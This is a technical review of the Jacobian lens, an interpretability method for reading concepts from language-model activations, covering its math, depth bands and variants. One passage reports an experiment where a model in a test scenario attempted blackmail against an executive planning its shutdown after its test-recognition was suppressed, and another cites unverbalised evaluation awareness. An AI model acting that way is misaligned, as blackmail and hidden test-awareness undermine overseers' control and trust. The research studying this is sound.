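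The Jacobian lens ranked the known intermediate concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six kinds of prompt tested, which included two-step questions, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. On two of the six, it ranked the concept only modestly higher than the logit lens did. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' vectors. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, which is acceptable for a method meant to show intermediate steps.

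The lens is therefore stable under changes to how it is computed. But every version averages over texts, so they would all lose the same context-dependent information.

### Conditioning does not survive averaging

Suppose the Jacobian is diag(1, 1) in half of all contexts and diag(1, −1) in the other half, where diag lists the entries on the diagonal. Both matrices preserve length, so each has a condition number of 1, but their mean is diag(1, 0), which is singular. A nudge along y changes the output by the nudge's full length in every context, but the changes point in opposite directions in the two halves and cancel in the mean. Two words that differ only along y would therefore get the same lens vector.

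Averaging many unrelated Jacobians can shrink the result in every direction. The mean of 1,000 independent random rotations typically has singular values of about 0.03, although each rotation's singular values are all 1. A network with perfect dynamical isometry at every input can therefore have a useless Jacobian lens.

Averaging can also improve conditioning. The matrices diag(100, 1) and diag(1, 100) each have a condition number of 100, but their mean is 50.5 times the identity. Ostrow and colleagues generalize this example in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* to matrices that have the same steeply declining singular values, assigned at random to a shared set of directions. As the number of matrices grows, the singular values of their mean approach a common value.

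The condition numbers of the individual Jacobians don't bound the condition number of their mean from above or below. The mean's largest singular value is at most the average of the individual largest singular values, but its smallest singular value has no comparable lower bound.

The same paper compared mean and individual Jacobians in four open language models, using the individual Jacobians whose spectra are described above. It reduced the 100 largest singular values of each matrix to a point on a two-dimensional plot, and did the same for the singular vectors. The mean differed visibly from the individual Jacobians. Because the plots use rescaled values, they do not show how large the difference is in condition number or effective rank. Still, one cannot assume that the effective rank of 6.7 for Llama's individual Jacobians also applies to a lens for Llama.

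Skip connections limit how much averaging loses, because they add the same identity term to the Jacobian in every context. If everything else cancelled, the Jacobian lens would become the logit lens, but this doesn't happen in Gemma-3-4B-it. Zahedi and colleagues found that a word's directions under the two lenses had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8 of 34, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Noise from averaging could also lower the similarity, but it would not make swaps work. At layer 20, swaps using the Jacobian lens changed the capital in 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 2 per cent for the logit lens, so the average must contain a response that many contexts share.

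### Strength and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive. Let K be the Jacobian from an activation to the final stream some number of tokens later, and let v be a unit nudge. The response Kv varies with the number of tokens between the two positions, called the lag, and with the context. They define three quantities:

- The magnitude a is the average length of Kv over all lags and contexts.
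- The coherence across positions, ρ_pos, compares lengths before and after averaging over lags. For each context, average the responses Kv over lags and take the length of the result. Then average these lengths over contexts and divide by a.
- The coherence across contexts, ρ_con, is the length of the response averaged over both lags and contexts, divided by the numerator of ρ_pos.

When the three are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel:

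‖J̄v‖ = a · ρ_pos · ρ_con

where J̄ is the mean Jacobian. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than their average length.

For example, suppose the responses at two successive lags are (2, 0) and (0, 2) in one context, and (2, 0) and (0, −2) in another. Every response has length 2, so a = 2. Averaging over lags gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of length 1.41, so ρ_pos is 0.71. Averaging these two vectors across contexts gives (1, 0), so ρ_con is also 0.71. The lens gain is 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 1, half the length of each response.

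The largest singular value of J̄ is the largest value this product can take. A small singular value in an individual Jacobian means that the later layers shrink a direction, but in J̄ it can also mean that they transmit the direction strongly but differently from input to input. The lens vectors of different words still merge when a few singular values dominate, as in the earlier example with κ, but this no longer implies that the words have merged in any single context.

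The formula also explains why the lens part of a concept vector can matter so much even though it accounts for so little of the variance. The gain depends on how later layers respond to a direction, not on how much activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the lens can account for almost all of the variance or almost none.

They measured all three quantities in the four language models, on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes that they had not used to fit the lens. The lens's leading directions were consistently more coherent than random ones, and all three measures declined from the first direction to the fiftieth. This is partly a consistency check, since the lens selects directions for a large product, but a large product did not guarantee that all three factors would contribute. Directions of high activation variance also had surprisingly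 large magnitudes, in one model about as large as most of the lens's own. The test covered one layer per model, one fitting dataset and only lags of at least one token, so it left out the same-position Jacobians, which contain the identity.

### Testing the theory where the answer is known

A toy problem allowed a sharper test. Ostrow and colleagues generated sequences from three hidden variables, each of which moves around a ring of eight states and occasionally jumps to a random one. A token reveals all three states with probability 0.2 and is otherwise blank. The best possible predictor, called a Bayes filter, keeps a running estimate of each variable. For this filter, the lens gain of a variable is

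α r / |1 − r e^(iθ)|

Here α is the share of an estimate that stays valid for one more step, r is α times the 0.8 probability that the next token is blank, and θ is the angle the variable turns per token. In one experiment, α is about 0.77 and r about 0.61. A variable that stays put has a gain of 1.22, while one that moves halfway round the ring at every token has a gain of 0.29. The two affect individual predictions equally strongly, but the moving variable has a lower gain because its effect changes sign from one token to the next.

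They then trained small two-layer transformers on such sequences and checked whether the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order:

- When the variables differed in persistence, the order was right in all eight training runs.
- When they differed in speed, it was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.
- When a marker in the preceding token determined whether to read a variable normally or inverted, the predicted order again held, but the results were noisier. For a variable inverted half the time, theory gives a coherence across contexts of zero, and the transformers' value was much higher.

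Real language models contain plenty of information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, and the theory predicts that the lens will underestimate it. To correct this, Ostrow and colleagues propose multiplying each response, before averaging, by a factor that rotates with the lag. For the variable that flips at every token, the factor would alternate between +1 and −1 and undo the flipping. This worked in the toy model, but they haven't shown that it uncovers such information in a language model.

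Zahedi and colleagues found signs of the same weakness across contexts. At a country's own token, the lens ranked the country's name first or second from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked words from the antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses ("flat" has 24, "decorative" has one) ranked worse, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 in the two tasks. They infer that a name has much the same effect in every context, whereas an ambiguous word does not until the model has resolved its sense. This is a correlation over a limited set of words, but low coherence across contexts would produce it.

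### Running the mean backwards

The conditioning of the mean matrix matters most when a method inverts it. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the lens from single tokens to phrases such as "black hole". They derive a vector for the phrase at one layer and then look for a vector at another layer that has the same effect through the lens. A plain inverse would magnify errors in weak directions enormously, so they add a penalty λ on the vector's length. This multiplies each component of the effect by

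σ² / (σ² + λ)

where σ is the component's singular value. At λ = 0.01, 99 per cent of a component with σ = 1 survives, but only 1 per cent of one with σ = 0.01.

Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the method ranked the correct phrase in the top ten for an average of 36.6 per cent of 2,400 prompts. Most failures occurred before ranking, when the method proposed candidate phrases. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to 80 to 99 per cent, depending on the model and the lens. Poor conditioning of the mean Jacobian therefore seems manageable with a suitable penalty, at least in the middle layers they used.

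### The mean Jacobian as a regression

Yan and colleagues interpret the lens as a forecast. Let h be an activation and y the average of the final residual streams at its own and all later positions. The linear map that predicts y from h with the smallest mean squared error has the slope

W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If y is a smooth function of h and the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the mean Jacobian is exactly equal to W by Stein's lemma. In one dimension, with y = f(h) and h a standard Gaussian variable, the density p satisfies p′(h) = −h · p(h), so integration by parts turns the average of f′(h) into the average of h · f(h), which is the regression slope. For f(h) = h³, both averages equal 3.

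When h is not Gaussian, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ a lot. For h³ under a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the average derivative is 6 and the regression slope is 12. Ostrow and colleagues object to the argument for this reason, since transformer activations have heavy tails, with massive activations as the extreme case.

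Yan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and derive that the gap equals the covariance between the output and a term that measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian at each point. Even the best slope leaves a second error, because no linear map can reproduce curvature. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller for source layers closer to the output. They take this to explain why the lens fails in early layers.

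The measurement supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem. Close to the output, the remaining layers change the stream little, so the mean Jacobian and the regression slope should both approach the identity whatever the distribution of activations. A shrinking gap between them is therefore not evidence that the activations become Gaussian. Yan and colleagues also report a combined error that adds a squared distance between outputs to a squared difference between matrices. These two terms have different units, so their relative weight depends on the scale of the activations.

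Another difficulty is that y also depends on the activations at other positions. Suppose y copies the activation z at an earlier position, and z has the same variance as h and a correlation of 0.9 with it. A regression of y on h alone gives a slope of 0.9, but the derivative of y with respect to h is zero because changing h doesn't change y. If all the activations are jointly Gaussian, the mean Jacobian equals the slope from a regression on the activations at every position.

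Gurnee and colleagues' distinction between causal and correlational lenses holds even in the Gaussian case, because a fitted lens can exploit a correlation with another position while the Jacobian lens cannot. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly. It concludes that the lens's failures can reveal something about the architecture, since the lens comes from the model's own derivatives and not from training on a decoding task.

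### Keeping the strongest pairs

The mean gives every pair of positions the same weight, even though their Jacobians differ greatly in size. Yan and colleagues define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian. In Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth. Some of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. The others involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

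They reasoned that the remaining pairs mostly add noise, so they rebuilt the lens using only the strongest pairs. They scored each version by counting the layer-position combinations where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words. They call this count a recall rate, though it is not a percentage.

| Pairs kept | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.6 |
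| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |

The gain at 10 to 20 per cent is uneven. At 20 per cent, the count for multilingual prompts rose from 40.1 to 48.4, but the count for two-step questions fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. All versions used the same 200 texts from one source, and the results have no error bars. A higher count can also include places where the model was not using the concept, so repeating the comparison with swaps would be worthwhile.

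Energy filtering discards weak pairs, but it would keep an incoherent pair whose Jacobian is large and points in a different direction in every text. Gurnee and colleagues tried nearly the opposite filter, dropping positions and texts with unusually large values, and that also made little difference.

### Averaging squared responses

Cancellation requires responses of opposite sign, so one way to prevent it is to square them first. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, do this for images. They compute

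M = E[JᵀJ]

where J is the Jacobian from one image patch's early activation to the final output of DINOv2-S, a vision model trained without human labels. For a nudge v, the number vᵀMv is the average squared length of the response. It cannot be negative, so nothing cancels. In the earlier example, JᵀJ is the identity for both diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1), so M is the identity too, whereas the mean Jacobian is singular.

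Saini and colleagues use M to measure how different two images look to a person. They compare images along the 64 of 384 directions to which the output responds most, which account for 76.5 per cent of the total squared response. The resulting distance had an average correlation of 0.905 with human ratings across four databases of distorted images. The 64 directions of greatest activation variance gave 0.851, and 64 random directions gave 0.772. Fitting took 100 unlabelled images and 35 seconds. A second fit with fresh samples recovered nearly the same directions, with an overlap of 0.962.

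The squared average cannot replace the Jacobian lens, because squaring discards the direction of the response. M shows that the output is sensitive to v but not whether v leads to "Paris" or "Rome". It could still reveal what the lens misses. For any direction v, the ratio

‖J̄v‖² / vᵀMv

lies between 0 and 1, provided both averages use the same Jacobians. In the two-matrix example it is 1 along x and 0 along y. A researcher could compute it for a concept vector obtained from labelled examples. A low ratio together with a large vᵀMv would mean that the concept strongly affects the output in individual contexts, but in ways that the average cancels. The lens could then fail to show the concept even though the model uses it.

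## At which depths do gradient readouts work in practice?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise in the early layers, concepts in the middle layers and next-word predictions in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues put the boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. In one example, they asked the model to count to five while introspecting. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done", the last two of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the next word of the answer instead.

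### How the boundaries were found

Gurnee and colleagues compared five properties of the lens across depth.

| Property | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of lens vectors between layers | One block of similar layers | A long second block | A small third block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
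| Persistence across positions | Near chance | Peaks | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Small | Rises sharply at the start | Rises again, by less |

The comparison between two layers uses the similarities between every pair of words' lens vectors at each layer. Centred kernel alignment scores how closely the two sets of similarities match, ignoring any rotation or uniform rescaling of the vectors. A boundary between blocks of layers therefore means that the angles between words' lens vectors have changed, whereas a perfectly conditioned change of coordinates would preserve them. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and sampling only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are.

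Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the lens's top few words include the model's own first choice for the next word.

Excess kurtosis shows whether a few words score far above the rest. It is the average fourth power of the scores' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve. If 100,000 words have bell-curve scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, changing 25 of those scores to 10 raises it to about 2.2. The near-zero values in early layers mean that no small group of words stands out.

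Persistence measures how often the readout's top word at one position is also its top word a few positions later, compared with how often this happens when positions are shuffled. The top word should stay the same for several positions if the readout reflects the topic, but keep changing if it reflects a prediction of the next word.

The properties in the table all come from the lens, so they alone cannot show whether an early layer lacks concepts or has concepts that the lens fails to detect.

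### Effective dimension and conditioning

Of these measures, effective dimension comes closest to testing conditioning. It is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the lens vectors. Suppose the words' output directions are spread evenly over two dimensions, and the Jacobian multiplies x by κ and leaves y unchanged. The x axis then accounts for κ²/(κ² + 1) of the variance. At κ = 1 this is half, so capturing 95 per cent takes both dimensions. At κ = 10 it is 99 per cent, so one dimension is enough.

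In Sonnet 4.5, the lens vectors occupy a small subspace in the early layers, then span most of the residual stream once the middle band begins. Their span grows again, by a smaller amount, near the output as the mean Jacobian approaches the identity.

The L/ℓ model also predicts improvement towards the output, but it predicts gradual improvement without a step. The comparison is loose because effective dimension depends on both the mean Jacobian and the unembedding matrix. A low value could mean that individual Jacobians stretch space unevenly or that they cancel when averaged. An uneven unembedding matrix could also lower the value, but that matrix is the same at every depth, so it cannot produce a step on its own.

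### What a single layer shows

Gurnee and colleagues also counted how many lens vectors are active at once. They approximated each activation by a non-negative combination of lens vectors and stopped adding vectors when the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the model and had a median of about 25 in the middle band. These vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

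Several related words can be active for one idea, so there are fewer separate concepts than active words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them appeared in the lens's top 25 somewhere in the band, but only one or two at any single layer. Reading a single layer can therefore miss most of what the band contains.

Inside the band, the next MLP also responds more strongly to lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed it unit vectors and compared the lengths of its outputs. Before the band, lens vectors produced about the same response as random directions. The response was roughly ten times as large within the band and fell again near the output. They fed in each vector alone, so the response may differ when the vector is part of a real activation.

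Editing the band can change the model's behaviour. In a test scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from every layer in the band. The share of runs in which the model's output described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Because they edited all these layers together, the result does not show which layers caused the change.

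### Do other language models have the same band?

The best depth for detecting uncertainty also lies in the middle-to-late layers of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) pulled back words that express doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and words that express certainty. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, they subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction. They then scored activations by how well they aligned with the resulting directions, and tested whether wrong answers scored higher than right ones of similar length. Performance varied substantially with depth in all three models.

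Poor conditioning especially affects differences between pulled-back directions, so this test is relevant to contrasts between concepts. But averaging over a dozen or more words on each side makes the test easier, and success at predicting errors does not show that individual words can be read. For their main experiments, Braun and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, which they had chosen in advance based on Gurnee and colleagues' results. The sweep is consistent with that choice.

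Other researchers have adopted the band without checking it on their own model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a "§" to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. All 22 of their lens readouts averaged over layers 24 to 58, which are equivalent to the band in Sonnet 4.5. The readouts did not reliably beat chance.

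Fixing the layers in advance avoids selecting a layer that scored well by chance. But if only a few layers carry the concept, averaging over 35 of them could obscure the signal. The choice of layers probably doesn't fully explain why the gradient readouts were unreliable, because linear probes with individually selected layers were unreliable too.

The apparent best depth also depends on how researchers score the readout. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found that different measures of a concept's visibility peaked about fifteen layers apart. Its main measure, the word's percentile rank in the vocabulary, hardly changes near the top, where ranks 1 and 25 differ by only 0.0001. In one condition, 92 per cent of the readings from layers 40 to 44 were above 0.999, so the measure flattened the differences between layers where the effect was strongest.

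### Decoding facts about a subject

A Jacobian averaged over one kind of question can work at earlier layers than a general lens. Hernandez and colleagues used their relation-specific mean Jacobian to read facts from the last token of a subject's name. For the sport an athlete plays, this worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Agreement with the model's own answer fell steeply after that.

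They suggest that later layers stop encoding information about the subject and start predicting the next word. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the word after the name is "plays", not "soccer". When they removed the relation from the prompt, so that the sport followed the name directly, the match kept improving in later layers. The late drop therefore depends on which word the model has to predict next. Better transport to the output cannot prevent the drop if the activation no longer carries the fact in a readable form.

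A readout can recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same statement. The model ranked the true answer first 2 per cent of the time, while their readout, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54 per cent of the time.

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the relation experiments on OLMo 3 7B, which has 32 layers, testing layers 5, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23. Layer 17 was best for 15 of the 28 relations, and the remaining 13 were spread across the other five layers. Some relations were easiest to decode in the first third of the network, where the general lens in Sonnet 4.5 shows noise. The Jacobians for examples of one relation in similar prompts probably agree more than those for unrelated texts, so they cancel less when averaged.

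This spread is only rough evidence about depth. Rohweder and colleagues chose each relation's layer using the same subjects on which they reported its score. For relations such as a person's father, the match was only 7 per cent even at the best layer, so the choice of layer means little. They used layer 17 for all relations in their own lens and did not test how sensitive it was to that choice.

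Methods that don't use gradients also read abstract information best in the middle layers. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce a model's answers to questions about a sentence, using only the model's activation for that sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probes could read surface features in early layers but read more abstract properties best in the middle layers.

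### Looped transformers

Researchers can separate depth from distance to the output by studying looped models, which reuse their layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compared an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, with two looped models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs the same 48 layers four times, and Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times.

In all three models, the mean Jacobian weakens with distance from its target because Jacobians differ more between texts as that distance grows. On a scale where the identity scores 1, the mean Jacobian in Ouro scores 1.24 one block before its target but only 0.13 to 0.3 when the target is more than a full loop away. Across 39 layers in Qwen, it scores 0.46, and the lens's top word matches the model's final prediction only 2 per cent of the time.

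Yet some concepts can still be read out over these long distances. The 39-layer lens in Qwen recovered "Italy" at its target from a riddle that never mentions Italy and refers only to the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The paper's explanation is that a few directions have consistent effects across texts and survive the averaging, while most cancel. This is one concept in one riddle, but it shows that a lens can be useful even when the matrix as a whole looks poor.

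A lens can also produce activations that are closer overall to the real ones and still lose a concept. In Ouro, activations from a lens from the second loop to the third had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for Qwen's lens, but the Ouro lens lost "Italy". Ouro is trained to predict the next word directly from the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its concepts into a form suited to that prediction, and the next loop re-encodes them nonlinearly, which a fixed matrix cannot reproduce.

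The lens showed only punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops when it was aimed at the model's final output. It showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards when it was aimed at the end of each loop instead. In Huginn, the lens works over only about two repetitions of the core, or eight layers, wherever it starts. Lenses covering the same distance in different repetitions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

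The number of active lens vectors forms a single band across depth in Sonnet 4.5, four separate bands in Ouro (one per loop), and a flat plateau across Huginn's repeated layers. Percentage of total depth is therefore a poor guide to where to read looped models like Ouro and Huginn. The distance to a target that the lens can reach matters more.

### Images

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built Jacobian lenses for models that answer questions about pictures. One lens reads the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language layers do. The Jacobian for this lens spans the rest of the encoder, a connector and every language layer, but the lens can still reveal objects and colours in individual patches of the image.

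This worked only after Huang and Wang subtracted the average activation for a set of ordinary photographs. Before that, the same uninformative words ranked highly for different images because the part of the activation shared across images added the same scores to every readout. Noise of this kind comes from the activation, not the Jacobian, so better conditioning would not remove it.

The lenses had similar uses across model sizes and families, but the models organised concepts differently internally. Anyone using a lens on a new vision-language model should therefore measure which of its layers are useful.

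### Which lens works best at which depth?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ most in the middle of a network. They differ less near the output because little computation remains. At the last layer the Jacobian is the identity, so the Jacobian lens and the logit lens are identical.

In the middle layers, the tuned lens tends to show the answer early because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, an activation that represents "spider" is good evidence that the model will say "8", so the tuned lens matches the output better by showing "8" than "spider". The tuned lens is therefore useful for finding when an answer becomes predictable, while the Jacobian lens is better for identifying the intermediate step.

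The Jacobian lens usually outperforms the logit lens in middle layers. Rohweder and colleagues tested how well each readout predicted which relations a linear map could decode. Their Jacobian-based lens did better than the logit lens in five of seven models. In OLMo 3 7B, the correlation was 0.77 for the Jacobian-based lens and 0.21 for the logit lens. In Qwen3 8B, however, the logit lens did better, at 0.79 to 0.62.

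Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the lenses on a different task. They trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B and used each lens to translate the main directions of the weight change into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave the word for the hidden behaviour a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. But it rarely improved the rank after they combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. A badly conditioned mean Jacobian could cause this, since a few dominant singular values would map many different directions to similar outputs.

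A refined version called the J++-lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. It also changes the backward pass, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

### Better transport, less legible concepts

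The prediction that transport improves towards the output broadly holds in Sonnet 4.5 and in Gemma-3-4B-it, where the Jacobian lens's directions grow steadily closer to those of the output words.

Kurtosis and persistence fall in the last layers, which shows that intermediate concepts become harder to read there. Transport works best near the output, but the activation there mostly represents the next word. The best layer for reading an intermediate concept is therefore usually earlier than the layer with the best-conditioned Jacobian.

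### A check for each layer

A researcher working with a new model can test each layer in three steps.

The first check is the effective rank of the mean Jacobian, calculated with the formula given earlier. If the effective rank is r, two random output directions pull back to vectors with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√r, which is 0.2 at r = 25 and 0.05 at r = 400. Related words may be much closer than random ones, so it also helps to compare the lens vectors for the words of interest. A low rank is only a warning, since "Italy" was still readable in Qwen even though most of the mean Jacobian had cancelled.

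**2. Compare two halves of the sample.** Build one lens from a random half of the texts and another from the rest. This takes no extra backward passes, because the full lens is the average of the two. If a word's two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, and their errors are independent, the full lens's vector has a cosine similarity of about

√(2c / (1 + c))

with the vector that unlimited texts would give. For c = 0.5 this is 0.82, and for c = 0.9 it is 0.97.

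The same test should cover differences between words. Suppose two lens vectors share a component of length 10 and differ by a component of length 1, and each half-sample adds an independent error of length 1 to each vector. The estimates from the two halves are then nearly identical for each word (c = 0.99) but only weakly aligned for the difference (c = 0.33). A researcher who checked only the individual words would wrongly conclude that the lens distinguishes the two words reliably.

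High agreement between the two halves shows that the lens uses enough texts, but it doesn't show that the lens is faithful, because both halves lose the same context-dependent effects. Splitting the texts by type, such as prose and code, can reveal some of these effects.

**3. Comparing readouts with interventions.** This test swaps the lens vectors of two concepts at each layer and records how often the answer changes as expected. The controls use random directions of equal length, and the whole activation copied from a prompt that contains the new concept. The copying control is important because edits at one position lose their effect in late layers whatever the method. Hernandez and colleagues found that even copying the whole activation worked less well in late layers, probably because later positions had already taken information about the original subject from earlier layers. A falling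 success rate for swaps is therefore evidence against the lens only if it falls faster than the rate for copying.

An edit may also fail because it removes too few directions. In one case in the looped-transformer experiments, removing one lens direction had no effect, but removing ten did. Token position also matters. Rohweder and colleagues found unusually large activations at the first token of a text in Qwen3 8B. When they added a line break before the subject's name so that it no longer came first, their lens's correlation with relation decoding rose from 0.34 to 0.66.

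## Are early layers empty of concepts, or does the gradient fail to read them?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The early layers may still be parsing the text, so that concepts worth naming form only later. Or the concepts may already be there in a form the lens can't read, because the averaged Jacobian links each layer to the end of the network and the early layers are furthest from it. Yan and colleagues favour a version of the second, in which the lens's approximation error grows with that distance.

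The tuned lens provides initial evidence, because it uses no gradients. In the early layers, its fitted matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from a term that is the same for every input. Training therefore found little in those layers that a linear map could use to predict the next word. But the tuned lens learns only to predict the model's output, so it could easily miss a concept that matters later in the text.

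### A change that does not depend on the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the boundary without using a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two countries, and α runs from 0 to 1. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. Each layer's score was the activation's position on the line from the pure-B activation (0) to the pure-A activation (1).

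In the early layers, the score rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed near 0 or 1 and flipped between them at a threshold. For the most ambiguous blends, early scores clustered around 0.5, while later ones split into two groups because the model settled on one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

The change is real but less abrupt than it appears in the lens measurements. The range of α over which the score rose from 10 to 90 per cent narrowed sharply between about 21 and 42 per cent of the network's depth.

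This experiment measures when the model settles on one reading, but the concept itself may be present earlier. An early layer could represent "France" at strength 0.7 and "Italy" at 0.3, and both would be readable. Lens readouts from the same experiment support this. When the input was a single country, its name appeared in the Jacobian lens after only a few layers, whereas ambiguous blends took until the 38 per cent mark.

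The score could also hide an early commitment, because the skip connection carries the blended input forward and that part of the activation always varies in proportion to α. Suppose this part accounts for 90 per cent of the squared distance between the two pure activations, and the other 10 per cent comes from computation that has already settled on A. If the two parts are at right angles, the score at α = 0.6 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, close to the 0.6 that a purely proportional response would give. The score would change more sharply with α as later layers added to the settled part, even if the computation had settled on A much earlier.

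### Three changes to the backward pass

If the gradient is at fault, a better backward pass should find concepts in earlier layers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for attribution patching. Relevance patching keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The model's forward computation stays the same. Three of the propagation rules differ from ordinary differentiation.

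The first rule treats the normalisation factor as a constant. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, and a patch replaces (5, 0) with (0, 5). The normalised vector goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The true derivative is zero along the original vector, so it gives a change of (0, 1), which includes the new direction but omits the removal of the old one. Holding the length at 5 gives the correct change, (−1, 1). The rule is exact whenever the two activations have the same length, which makes it well suited to swapping one activation for another.

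The second rule makes the activation function linear. Many models use SiLU (also called Swish), x · sigmoid(x), and the rule holds the sigmoid constant. At x = −3 the true slope is about −0.09, so the gradient predicts that raising x to 3 will lower the output by 0.53, but the output actually rises by 3. The rule uses a slope of 0.05 and predicts a rise of 0.28, which has the right sign but is still far too small. The rule's slope is never negative because it equals the sigmoid, which is also SiLU's average slope between zero and the current input.

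The third rule, the half-rule, applies to gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers calculated from the same vector. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but gradient × activation assigns 6 to each of them, or 12 in total. The half-rule assigns 3 to each. Without it, the count would double at every gated MLP, so a route through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times. But when a patch changes only one of the two numbers, the gradient is exactly right and the half-rule predicts only half the true effect.

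### Agreement with real interventions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts like the John and Mary example, in eight models. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of actually patching the activations. The table shows the results for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
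|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its gains were usually smaller for attention outputs, where the experiments kept the ordinary gradient through attention. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so its improvement must come from the first two rules.

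The residual stream matters most here because a lens reads it. RelP raised the correlation there in every model, but only to 0.55 in Qwen2-7B, the largest. All these results come from one task with a fixed sentence structure.

In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, RelP matched integrated gradients at finding the features that Pythia-70M relies on, using a single backward pass where integrated gradients needed ten steps. This makes sense because the second rule already averages each unit's slope between zero and its input.

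### Concepts in the early layers

The R-lens uses the three rules to build a Jacobian lens and leaves attention unchanged. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the published collection of these lenses, covers eight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. For each model, it contains an ordinary lens and an R-lens fitted to the same 25 texts.

The R-lens's developers looked for known unspoken concepts among each lens's top ten words. Their prompts included two-step questions, foreign-language text, short descriptive passages, misspellings and rhymes. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. It did better in all the other models, both in the first half of the layers and overall. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the biggest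 model tested.

Individual examples show how much earlier a concept can appear:

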